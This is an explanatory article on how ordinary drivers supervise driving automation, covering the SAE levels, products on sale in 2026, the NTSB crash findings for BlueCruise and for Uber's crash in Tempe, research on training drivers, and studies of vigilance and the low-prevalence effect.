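# Ordinary Drivers and Driving Automation: Inattention, Misunderstanding and Short Response Times

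## What driving automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Driving automation is any system that does some or all of a car's steering, braking and accelerating for a sustained period. The simplest systems hold a speed or keep the car in its lane, and the most advanced can drive it across a city. Nearly every car sold to private buyers with such a system still needs someone behind the wheel, either to watch the road throughout or to take over at short notice. That person is usually an ordinary driver, meaning a licensed private motorist whom nobody has trained, selected or checked to use the system. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, investigate how well ordinary drivers can do either job.

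Engineers and regulators classify these systems using a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. Each level is defined by which parts of the driving the system performs and which remain with a person, not by how well the system drives.

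### The parts of the driving task

Driving a car means steering it, controlling its speed, and watching for and reacting to other vehicles, people, debris and signals. The SAE standard calls this watching and reacting "object and event detection and response". Someone or something must also act as the fallback, which either continues driving or brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was built for. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task.

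The table shows who does what while a system is on and working within its intended conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver |
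| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits on conditions, and nobody sells it. A level describes a function while it is running, not the car, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single trip as the driver switches functions on and off.

A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. At Level 3 the system also takes over monitoring the road from the driver. This is a much larger change than the step from Level 1 to Level 2, but the driver may see no sign of it, because the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at both Level 2 and Level 3.

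### Level 2: the driver watches all the time

Adaptive cruise control and lane centring are common functions that make a Level 2 system when they run together. Either one alone is Level 1. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, slows the car to keep its distance behind a slower one, and speeds up again when the lane clears. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. After two deadly collisions in 2024, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the combination in detail for one product, Ford's BlueCruise in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver of such a car must still supervise the surroundings constantly, respond to objects and events, and take over when the automation fails. The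 driver may have to take over without an alarm, because only the driver can catch an error that the system neither detects nor announces (a silent failure).

The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, meaning those its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and that sudden braking for no reason affects surrounding traffic. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves it almost entirely to the driver to notice and avoid a car stopped in the lane of a 70 mph highway. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the cut-off.

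Level 2 systems come in hands-on and hands-free versions, and Ford's BlueCruise has both. The hands-on mode works on any type of road with suitable lane markings, lane width and curvature, at up to 113 mph, and the car checks both the force on the steering wheel and the direction of the driver's gaze. The hands-free mode works only on certain limited-access highways that a supplier has mapped in detail, at cruise speeds of up to 80 mph, and the car checks only the driver's gaze, using a camera on the steering column. The driver has the same responsibility in both modes. Ford's manual states, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

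Most people who own such a car also have some emergency functions, which are easy to confuse with the automation. Forward collision warning shows an alert and sounds a chime when the sensors detect a hazard ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not responded adequately, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. Both act briefly, and the driver keeps driving throughout. A car with only these functions is therefore at Level 0, where the human performs every part of the driving task "even when enhanced by warning or intervention systems", in the wording given in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*.

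A Mach-E driver could switch off emergency braking until the next start of the car and still engage BlueCruise. Even when switched on, emergency braking would not reliably have responded to a stationary car that the cruise control missed. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar systems, at high speed and at night, to identify a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it.

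### Level 3: the driver may look away but must come back

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, including responding to hazards, and the person may do something else. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers using the two Level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany could watch a film or read a book in slow traffic.

Those set conditions, which include roads, speeds and weather, are called the system's operational design domain. Level 2 systems have one too (BlueCruise's mapped highways are an example), but at Level 3 the person has to resume driving when the car reaches the domain's limits. The domain can be narrow. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and BMWBLOG reported that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked at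 up to 95 km/h in Germany. InsideEVs found that in the United States it worked only on certain stretches of highway in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather and where the cameras could read the lane markings.

Suppose a driver is reading in a motorway jam when rain sets in. The system detects that conditions are no longer suitable and issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The driver has to put down the book, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, and steer or brake. With Drive Pilot, the driver had to be ready again "within a few seconds", according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*.

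If the driver does not respond, the car needs to perform what engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre. In its simplest form, the system brings the car to a stop in its lane or at the roadside. At Level 3 the driver is formally the fallback, but the 2021 revision of the SAE standard clarified that some automated fallback is possible, as the trade magazine Assembly reported. At Level 4 the system must reach a safe stop without anyone's help, so nobody in the car needs to be awake.

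A Level 2 car may also stop itself, but because the driver is inattentive. If a BlueCruise driver keeps looking away through a series of increasingly urgent alerts, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a standstill. A Level 3 system, by contrast, issues a takeover request because of its own limits. That request is only as reliable as the system's ability to detect those limits, and a driver who is reading a book has no other warning.

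### What private buyers can use in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) attempts more than any other Level 2 system on general sale in the United States. It aims to take a car from the driveway to the destination, including on city streets (Levin, December 2026, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). It is still Level 2, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task, and Tesla now sells the package in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American buyers still pay $99 a month for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla has promised an unsupervised version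 in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise do less. Both keep up with highway traffic, follow the lane and pass slower cars, but Levin notes that they do not handle interchanges, merges or splits. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that Ford put more than half a million equipped vehicles on the road in 2025 and that its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles. Ford plans a second generation for 2027 that will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp. British drivers can also take their hands off the wheel on the motorway, as McNamara, in *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, found in November 2026.

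Several other carmakers are copying Tesla's approach. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Mercedes plans to launch MB.Drive Assist Pro in spring 2027 and that BMW has a rival due the same year. The industry now calls such systems "Level 2++", a label also used in King's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (2026). The SAE scale has no such level. The plus signs mean that the system can handle more manoeuvres on more kinds of road, but the driver still has to watch exactly as before.

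Such systems may have spread furthest into ordinary cars in China. As of July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars there had Level 2 functions and 34.2 percent had navigate-on-autopilot, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Navigate-on-autopilot follows a route from the navigation system, changing lanes and taking ramps under the driver's supervision; some versions also work in cities. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) quotes an executive of the carmaker Changan who put the penetration of the city version at 20.9 percent and its actual use below 6.3 percent. In a survey by Soochow Securities, 31 percent of owners used it frequently and 20 percent were afraid to. These figures suggest that many owners will have had little practice when they do switch it on. A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 2 systems, which applies from January 2027 to new models seeking approval,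 requires navigate-on-autopilot to disengage before intersections.

Fewer new cars now offer Level 3. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class facelift of January 2026, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS, the only other Mercedes that offered it, to lose it as well. BMW then removed Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series, two years after introducing it as a €6,000 option. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that both companies had concluded that the technology was expensive and usable in only a few situations. In November BMW was still citing weak demand but continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). A private buyer in Germany or the United States will therefore struggle to find a new Level 3 car at the end of 2026, although people who bought one earlier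 may still have the function.

This may be a pause. General Motors intends to start selling an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). China granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Much of the Chinese activity is still testing. BYD, for example, has only now obtained a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

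The market has moved towards systems that do more of the driving but still rely on the driver to do all of the monitoring. A Tesla crossing a city at Level 2 performs far more manoeuvres than a BMW did when creeping through a traffic jam at Level 3, yet the Tesla's driver has to be more attentive.

Tesla has also begun to offer a car whose owner is only a passenger, with no driving to supervise or take over. According to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, invited buyers can order the two-seat Cybercab for $29,990. It is normally built without a steering wheel or pedals and drives only inside Tesla's robotaxi service areas in parts of Texas and Florida.

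### What is special about these users

Private motorists differ in three ways from most people who supervise automation for a living. The first is that motorists have no training for the task. Lambert (2026) reported in October 2026, in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*, that American renters can now book a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) through Turo, a car-rental platform. A renter can therefore be supervising the system in traffic on the same day they first encounter it.

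Nobody else controls which road a driver takes, at what hour or in what weather, or whether the driver is rested and sober. BlueCruise allowed one of the two drivers in the NTSB investigation to travel hands-free at 3:16 in the morning, after drinking, at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

Drivers also have only seconds to respond, and at 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres every second. A Level 3 driver has a few seconds after the takeover request to stop reading and start driving. A Level 2 driver whose car has failed to detect a stopped vehicle gets no request, and must respond within whatever distance is left when they look up.

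## How ordinary drivers differ from trained operators, and what training changes

Most research on how people supervise automation comes from aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. The people in those studies had professional training, an employer and usually a colleague. A motorist using lane centring has a similar task but very little of that support, so the findings only partly apply. Motorists will probably struggle with anything that trained pilots find hard, but a remedy that works for pilots may fail in a private car because it depends on support that only an airline provides.

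### Pilots and motorists compared

The table compares an airline pilot with a private motorist whose car has a Level 2 system.

| | Airline pilot | Private motorist |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Professional licence, medical examinations, employer's screening | Ordinary driving licence |
| Training on the particular system | Course and test for that type of aircraft | None required |
| Later checks | Regular tests, largely in simulators | None on the automation |
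| Written procedures | Checklists for normal and abnormal events, which crews rehearse | Owner's manual, which the driver may never open |
| Second person | Another pilot, with monitoring duties | Perhaps a passenger, with no duties |
| Condition of the vehicle | Maintenance schedule, and rules on which faults forbid departure | Mostly the owner's judgement between official inspections |
| Usual time to respond | Often minutes in cruise, much less near the ground | Seconds |

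These protections compensate for one another's failures. If a pilot forgets a step, a colleague can read out the checklist, and in cruise they usually have time to go through it. A motorist who cannot remember how the car treats stationary traffic cannot look it up at 70 mph.

Motorists do have some advantages over pilots. Driving is easier to learn than flying, and most people with a Level 2 car still drive by hand every week, so they keep practising the task they may have to take back. A car can also stop, which an aircraft in the air cannot, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a hazard.

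### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known argument about how automation affects the people who supervise it. It is mainly about process plants, with a few examples from the flight deck.

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

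Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and then correct back and forth. This skill fades without use, particularly the sense of how strongly to act and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the automation may handle the plant like a beginner. The loss of skill is a greater problem because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

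The operator must also know how the plant behaves, and people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information.

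Operators also have difficulty monitoring automation, because people cannot watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour. Automation takes away the routine work that kept operators skilled and informed, but leaves them to handle the rare cases that most require skill and knowledge of the situation. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, which is why Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

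That conclusion depends on how quickly a failure unfolds, which matters more for cars than for most plants. Bainbridge considered manual intervention workable if a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If there is less time, thoroughly practised responses can help, provided that the operator rehearses them often on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, "reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever the investment needed". If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

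When a Level 2 system fails to detect a stationary car, a driver who is watching the road will usually have time to brake. But if the driver looks up late, automatic braking is the only adequate safeguard, by Bainbridge's reasoning.

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) introduced an article he wrote with Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins, two researchers on cockpit automation, about how these problems affect driving. Drivers have much less time to respond than pilots. If a driver needs ten seconds to understand the situation again, a car at 60 mph will travel about 900 feet in that time. A car in traffic nearly always has something to hit within that distance, while an airliner in cruise seldom does. Drivers may also know less about the system they are supervising. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose what they had learned about a plant, but a new owner of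 a Level 2 car may never have learned how it behaves.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human-factors engineering for treating human variability as a liability to be controlled with training, procedures, design and automation, when few of those measures would work without people's ability to adapt. Bainbridge similarly called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A driver who learns that the car wanders at a particular exit, and takes the wheel there in good time, is adapting in a way that no manual prescribes and that training in rules alone would not teach. A driver looking at a phone is unlikely to adapt in this way, however, because people can adapt only to what they notice.

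### A trained operator in Tempe

If lack of training were the main problem, trained people should supervise well. A 2018 crash is a hard test of this idea because the person behind the wheel was a paid supervisor. Late on the evening of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene, which is close to what a Level 2 driver has to do.

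According to the NTSB, Uber considered only applicants who were at least 21 and had committed no more than three minor driving violations in the previous three years. Training lasted at least three weeks. On a closed track, trainees encountered motorised dummies, to teach them to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. After passing a written test and a driving test, they went out on public roads with a mentor. Operators were required to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator in the Tempe crash had also attended refresher classes, completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

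That night the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict the pedestrian's path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its design relied on the operator to act. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

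Ignorance does not explain this, because the course covered the system's limitations, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and company policy made using a phone at the wheel a dismissal offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators who had broken the phone rule, even though its supervisors rarely looked at footage from the in-car cameras. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

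Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's operators had support from a second employee, who rode in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB judged the probable cause of the crash to be the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight and lack of measures against "automation complacency" among the contributing factors.

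In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to that ranking, arguing that so many uneventful runs over the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable and that talk of complacency blames the operator's state of mind. A company that sends people round the same loop dozens of times should expect some of them to stop watching, but the operator also chose to stream a television show for the whole trip, which Uber had forbidden. Whoever was more to blame, three weeks of training and 73 completed runs had not kept the operator watching the road.

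Uber's remedies went well beyond training. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it expanded the training course and added annual recertification, but it also put the second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the person driving looks away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. It also left on the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which it had disabled before the crash whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that the factory system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case because the simulations assumed that the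 sensors worked ideally, but they fit Bainbridge's view that very fast failures require an automatic response.

A single crash can't establish a failure rate, and most of Uber's test drives ended without harm. But the crash shows that selection, training and practice are not enough by themselves. Private owners have less of all three, and no company staff who might review footage of their driving.

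### How owners learn in practice

Most private owners teach themselves. DeGuzman (2023) surveyed North American drivers, including 90 who owned a car with adaptive cruise control, for the University of Toronto doctoral thesis *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. The owner's manual was these owners' most common source of information, but only about half had read it. Dealership staff and videos came next, and 31 percent said they had learned by trial and error. About three-quarters had used more than one method.

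Trial and error was the only one of these methods that DeGuzman found to be significantly associated with knowing more about adaptive cruise control. Perhaps people who experiment also pay attention to the results. But experience teaches drivers only about the situations they happen to meet. Earlier research reviewed in the thesis found that drivers gradually forget limitations they have read about but never encountered, and someone might drive for years before coming up behind a stopped car in the fast lane.

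Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, in a 2022 study that DeGuzman reviews, followed people who had recently bought a car with adaptive cruise control. After six months, these owners were significantly more confident that they knew the system's limitations, but the improvement in their knowledge scores was only marginally significant. They scored higher than people with neither experience nor training, but lower than people without experience who had been trained with material based on an owner's manual. The trained group also took over fastest in a simulator, followed by the owners.

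People who rent or borrow a car do not have even those six months. The Turo customer described earlier may have the car for only an afternoon. Someone who buys the car second-hand from a private seller will usually miss whatever a dealer would have explained.

### What training does for knowledge

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (2025), from the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research charity, reports two experiments on short training courses for drivers, with 60 people in each. In the first, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they work poorly. One group learned only this, another also answered questions and received feedback, and another was also taught about drivers' own weaknesses, such as distraction and misplaced trust. The second experiment compared videos with sessions in a real car, and passive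 demonstrations with active practice. In both experiments, participants then drove a simulator through situations that the automation could not handle reliably.

Every kind of training generally improved what people knew. Feedback produced the largest gains, and sessions in a car did more than videos. But the researchers found no evidence that any of the training led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. Some groups responded faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern. Each group had only about 15 or 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. And since everybody received some training, the simulator drives could only compare kinds of training with each other, not with no training.

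Other experiments have found a similar gap between what people know and what they do. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues that DeGuzman describes, drivers had classroom lessons on the system's limitations and reminders in the car to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Thirty percent still hit a stationary inflatable car, and many of them said afterwards that they had trusted or expected the system to deal with it. Explaining the engineering does not seem to help much either. Boelhouwer and colleagues taught people how the sensors work and how far they reach, but these people were no better at judging when to take over than people who had been told nothing.

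The tone of training can matter as much as the facts in it. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International described an experiment in which 90 people drove the same vehicle after an introduction to its driving assistance. Half heard that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The other half heard that it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that gave more weight to its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more confident afterwards, in some cases too confident, and, according to DeGuzman, spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Drivers also kept their hands and feet further from the controls for longer after a live demonstration on the road than after a manual or a video, perhaps because seeing the system work well reassured them.

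The limitations of driving automation are hard to teach partly because there are so many. DeGuzman discusses a minimum syllabus, modelled on what airlines teach pilots about automation, with 26 elements covering the car, human attention and the driver's role. Airlines had started by adding pages to manuals, but found that pilots could not absorb them all. Motorists who are not required to take a course are unlikely to sit through a long one.

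DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, tested whether drivers could be taught fewer of the limitations of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), which include adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Sixty-two Canadian drivers, half of whom had used such systems before, each watched a training video of about eight minutes. The limitation-focused version covered 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control might fail and 21 in which lane keeping might. The responsibility-focused version showed only two situations, each once with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, and once with a driver who was watching the road and avoided the crash. Participants watched dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and again four to nine weeks later, and said whether they would leave the automation on or take over.

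The short list worked about as well as the long one. Both videos lowered people's trust in situations that the systems could not handle, and it was still lower at the follow-up. Newcomers also became better at telling when they would need to take over and kept that improvement, while experienced users did not change significantly. The limitation-focused video made people more inclined than the other group to say that they would take over whether or not it was necessary, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Among newcomers, 44 percent of those who watched the long list were less interested in using the systems afterwards, against 13 percent in each of the other groups, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

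This is the best evidence that a brief lesson can have effects that last some weeks. However, it is based on what people said they would do, and some of their answers were discouraging. Before training, 61 percent said they would be more willing to do things like texting if the automation was on, and about half still said so afterward. Nine people said the training would lead them to do more of this. One experienced user understood lane keeping correctly but applied that knowledge unsafely, explaining that it gave "a larger margin for error" when glancing away to text.

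### Attention and practised responses

DeGuzman put drivers in a simulator with a distracting task available and a monitoring system that warned them if they looked away too long. One group had no training, one had limitation-focused training and one had responsibility-focused training. Before any sign of trouble appeared, the responsibility-focused group made 75 percent fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the distracting task than the untrained group, and 65 percent fewer than the limitation-focused group. Both figures are imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from 4 to 87 percent fewer.

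So training can affect where people look, at least for a while. But these drivers had watched the video shortly beforehand, and a warning system reinforced it. The Tempe operator had finished her course months earlier and had since driven the same loop dozens of times without incident. No experiment described here has followed trained motorists for that long. The simulator study also found that training had no significant effect on whether people took over or how close they came to the vehicle ahead.

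When drivers did take over, those with responsibility-focused training acted earlier than both other groups, according to the thesis. The journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024), reports instead that the responsibility-focused and untrained groups both took over faster than the limitation-focused group. If the later analysis is right, drivers who had just watched a long list of limitations were slower than untrained drivers, possibly because they were trying to work out whether the situation was on the list.

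Training can also have drivers practise a response rather than learn facts. For takeover requests at Level 3, researchers at the University of Nottingham have taught people a fixed routine of checking, assessing and taking over. *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)*, from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, reports that drivers with this training first glanced at the road an average of 7.3 seconds after the request, against 21 seconds in a comparison group. They also went on glancing at their other activity for an average of 1.8 seconds, compared with 11.2. These differences are large, and training suits this task because a takeover request marks the exact moment to start the routine. A silent failure at Level 2 gives no such cue. Even the trained drivers took more than seven seconds on average to look up, which would be too slow for some situations on the road.

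Drivers also have to remember a routine like this after long periods without using it. Bainbridge thought that fast manual responses need frequent rehearsal on a realistic simulator, which private motorists do not have. Drivers could perhaps get some of their training in the car, and the AAA Foundation has tested interactive lessons that run during a drive. The researchers fixed the route in advance, expected light traffic and started the lessons only at places they considered safe. They measured whether drivers engaged with the lessons, but did not establish whether the lessons work.

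PACTS (2023), a British road-safety body, warns that long-term use of automated driving may also erode ordinary driving skill, which could raise the risk of a collision when the driver resumes control. It draws a parallel with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Inconsistent airspeed measurements had disrupted the autopilot, and the pilots made errors in resuming control. The crash is not clear evidence of the effect of lost skill, because some investigators also criticised the cockpit's instruments for not giving the pilots all the information they needed.

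It is plausible that drivers will lose manual skill as cars automate, but this is still mostly a forecast, because today's owners learned to drive by hand and do much of their driving that way. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about the automated plants of 1983, which were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A new driver would be in a similar position if their first car did most of the steering and they got little practice except when the system disengaged.

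### Whether anyone has to be trained

When DeGuzman was writing in 2023, drivers did not have to be trained to use these systems, and no licensing authority appears to have introduced a requirement since. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) calls for more training and warns that unprepared drivers are more likely to misunderstand what the automation can do and then misuse it. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) includes work on guidance for people who teach drivers about these systems, which may improve courses but does not require anyone to take them.

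## Why people watch reliable automation badly

A driver can stay off the phone, watch the road for the whole trip and still miss a Level 2 system's mistake. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth found that British radar operators lost 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency after half an hour on watch. Their task was much like a Level 2 driver's, because nearly everything they saw was normal and the events they had to notice were rare and came without an alarm.

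### Four terms for failing attention

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, a term that doesn't specify a cause. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on drivers using automation and found that researchers often propose two causes, passive fatigue and mind-wandering.

Passive fatigue is a loss of attention caused by a task that demands too little. It differs from active fatigue, which follows hard work, and from sleepiness caused by too little sleep, so even a rested driver can experience it on an easy road. During mind-wandering, a driver thinks about things unrelated to driving, often while still looking at the road.

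Drivers are out of the loop when they no longer control the car and do not follow events around it closely enough to take back control well. They lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 paper on Level 2 driving, links this state to hands-off automation, when drivers look less at the centre of the road and less often at places where danger might appear. A driver can be out of the loop within minutes, whereas a vigilance decrement builds up over time spent watching.

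Drivers whose attention is failing can also start to distract themselves deliberately. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people whose vigilance has declined are more prone to distraction and drowsiness, and more likely to turn to something other than driving. Some drivers who pick up a phone may therefore have tried to stay attentive first.

### From the clock test to the simulated car

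Mackworth turned the radar operators' problem into a laboratory test. People watched a pointer that moved around a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and pressed a button when it made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. Sessions usually lasted two hours, and people detected notably fewer double jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's warning that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour rests on this work, as Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) point out in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. In later studies, most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levelled off.

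Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, moved the test into a driving simulator, where participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the automation drove. Their reactions slowed over the drive, and they detected fewer hazards. By the end they were detecting 30 percent fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the drive as demanding and stressful, although they did not have to steer or brake.

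The same researchers then varied how difficult it was to keep watch. Sixty drivers, most of them young students, travelled along a straight road in fog and passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 stuck out into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Drivers detected fewer of these when the cars came more often, and also when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that the ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21 percent over the 40 minutes. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second.

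Neither experiment included manual driving for comparison, so the decline might have come from the dull road rather than the automation. A later study by Greenlee's group did. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, report that detection in that study did not differ significantly overall but deteriorated more over time with Level 2 automation. As the drive went on, drivers using automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones, while manual drivers' performance held steady.

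### Too much work or too little

Researchers disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. One explanation is that attention is limited, and watching uses it up faster than people can replenish it. If so, people should miss more when watching is harder, as they did in the fog experiment, and they should find the task tiring, which they also did.

The opposite account is underload, in which the driver has so little to do that they stop engaging with the task and their mind wanders. In one variant of this account, attentional capacity itself shrinks to match an undemanding task, so the driver has too little when an emergency occurs.

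Which of these accounts is right affects what a carmaker should do. Extra driving-related duties might help an underloaded driver but would make matters worse for an overloaded one, who would benefit more if the automation were restricted to roads that are easier to supervise.

The evidence does not settle whether passive fatigue or mind-wandering explains why drivers monitor automation poorly. Of the papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, 11 mentioned one or both as possible causes, and researchers often attributed the same measurements to different causes. Slower responses, longer blinks and low ratings of effort could fit either. Heart rate modestly favours passive fatigue, because it tended to be lower with automation, whereas research outside automated driving has linked mind-wandering to a higher heart rate.

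Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving. This fits poorly with a simple underload account, although an average over many roads and systems could hide both overloaded and underloaded drivers. The fog experiment is also limited as evidence for overload, because judging 15 or 30 cars a minute is far busier than supervising a car on an empty motorway. A person could lack the attention to keep up with the first task and still lose interest in the second.

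### Rare hazards are easier to miss

Another explanation is that people who seldom encounter a signal come to expect it less and become less ready to report it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and first studied it in tasks such as searching luggage for weapons and medical scans for tumours.

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) used dashcam footage to test how the frequency of hazards affects drivers' ability to detect them. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips lasting 333 milliseconds and pressed a key to report whether each contained a hazard that would need an immediate response, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. After each clip, they learned whether they were right. The researchers varied only how many of the clips contained a hazard.

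Viewers missed 18 percent of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40 percent when only 4 percent of clips did. In another experiment, 32 people missed 37 percent of hazards at a prevalence of 10 percent and 57 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent. The 57 percent figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards in that session. Half of the 32 people had read a warning that observers often miss rare events and an instruction to look out for them, but the warning made no significant difference.

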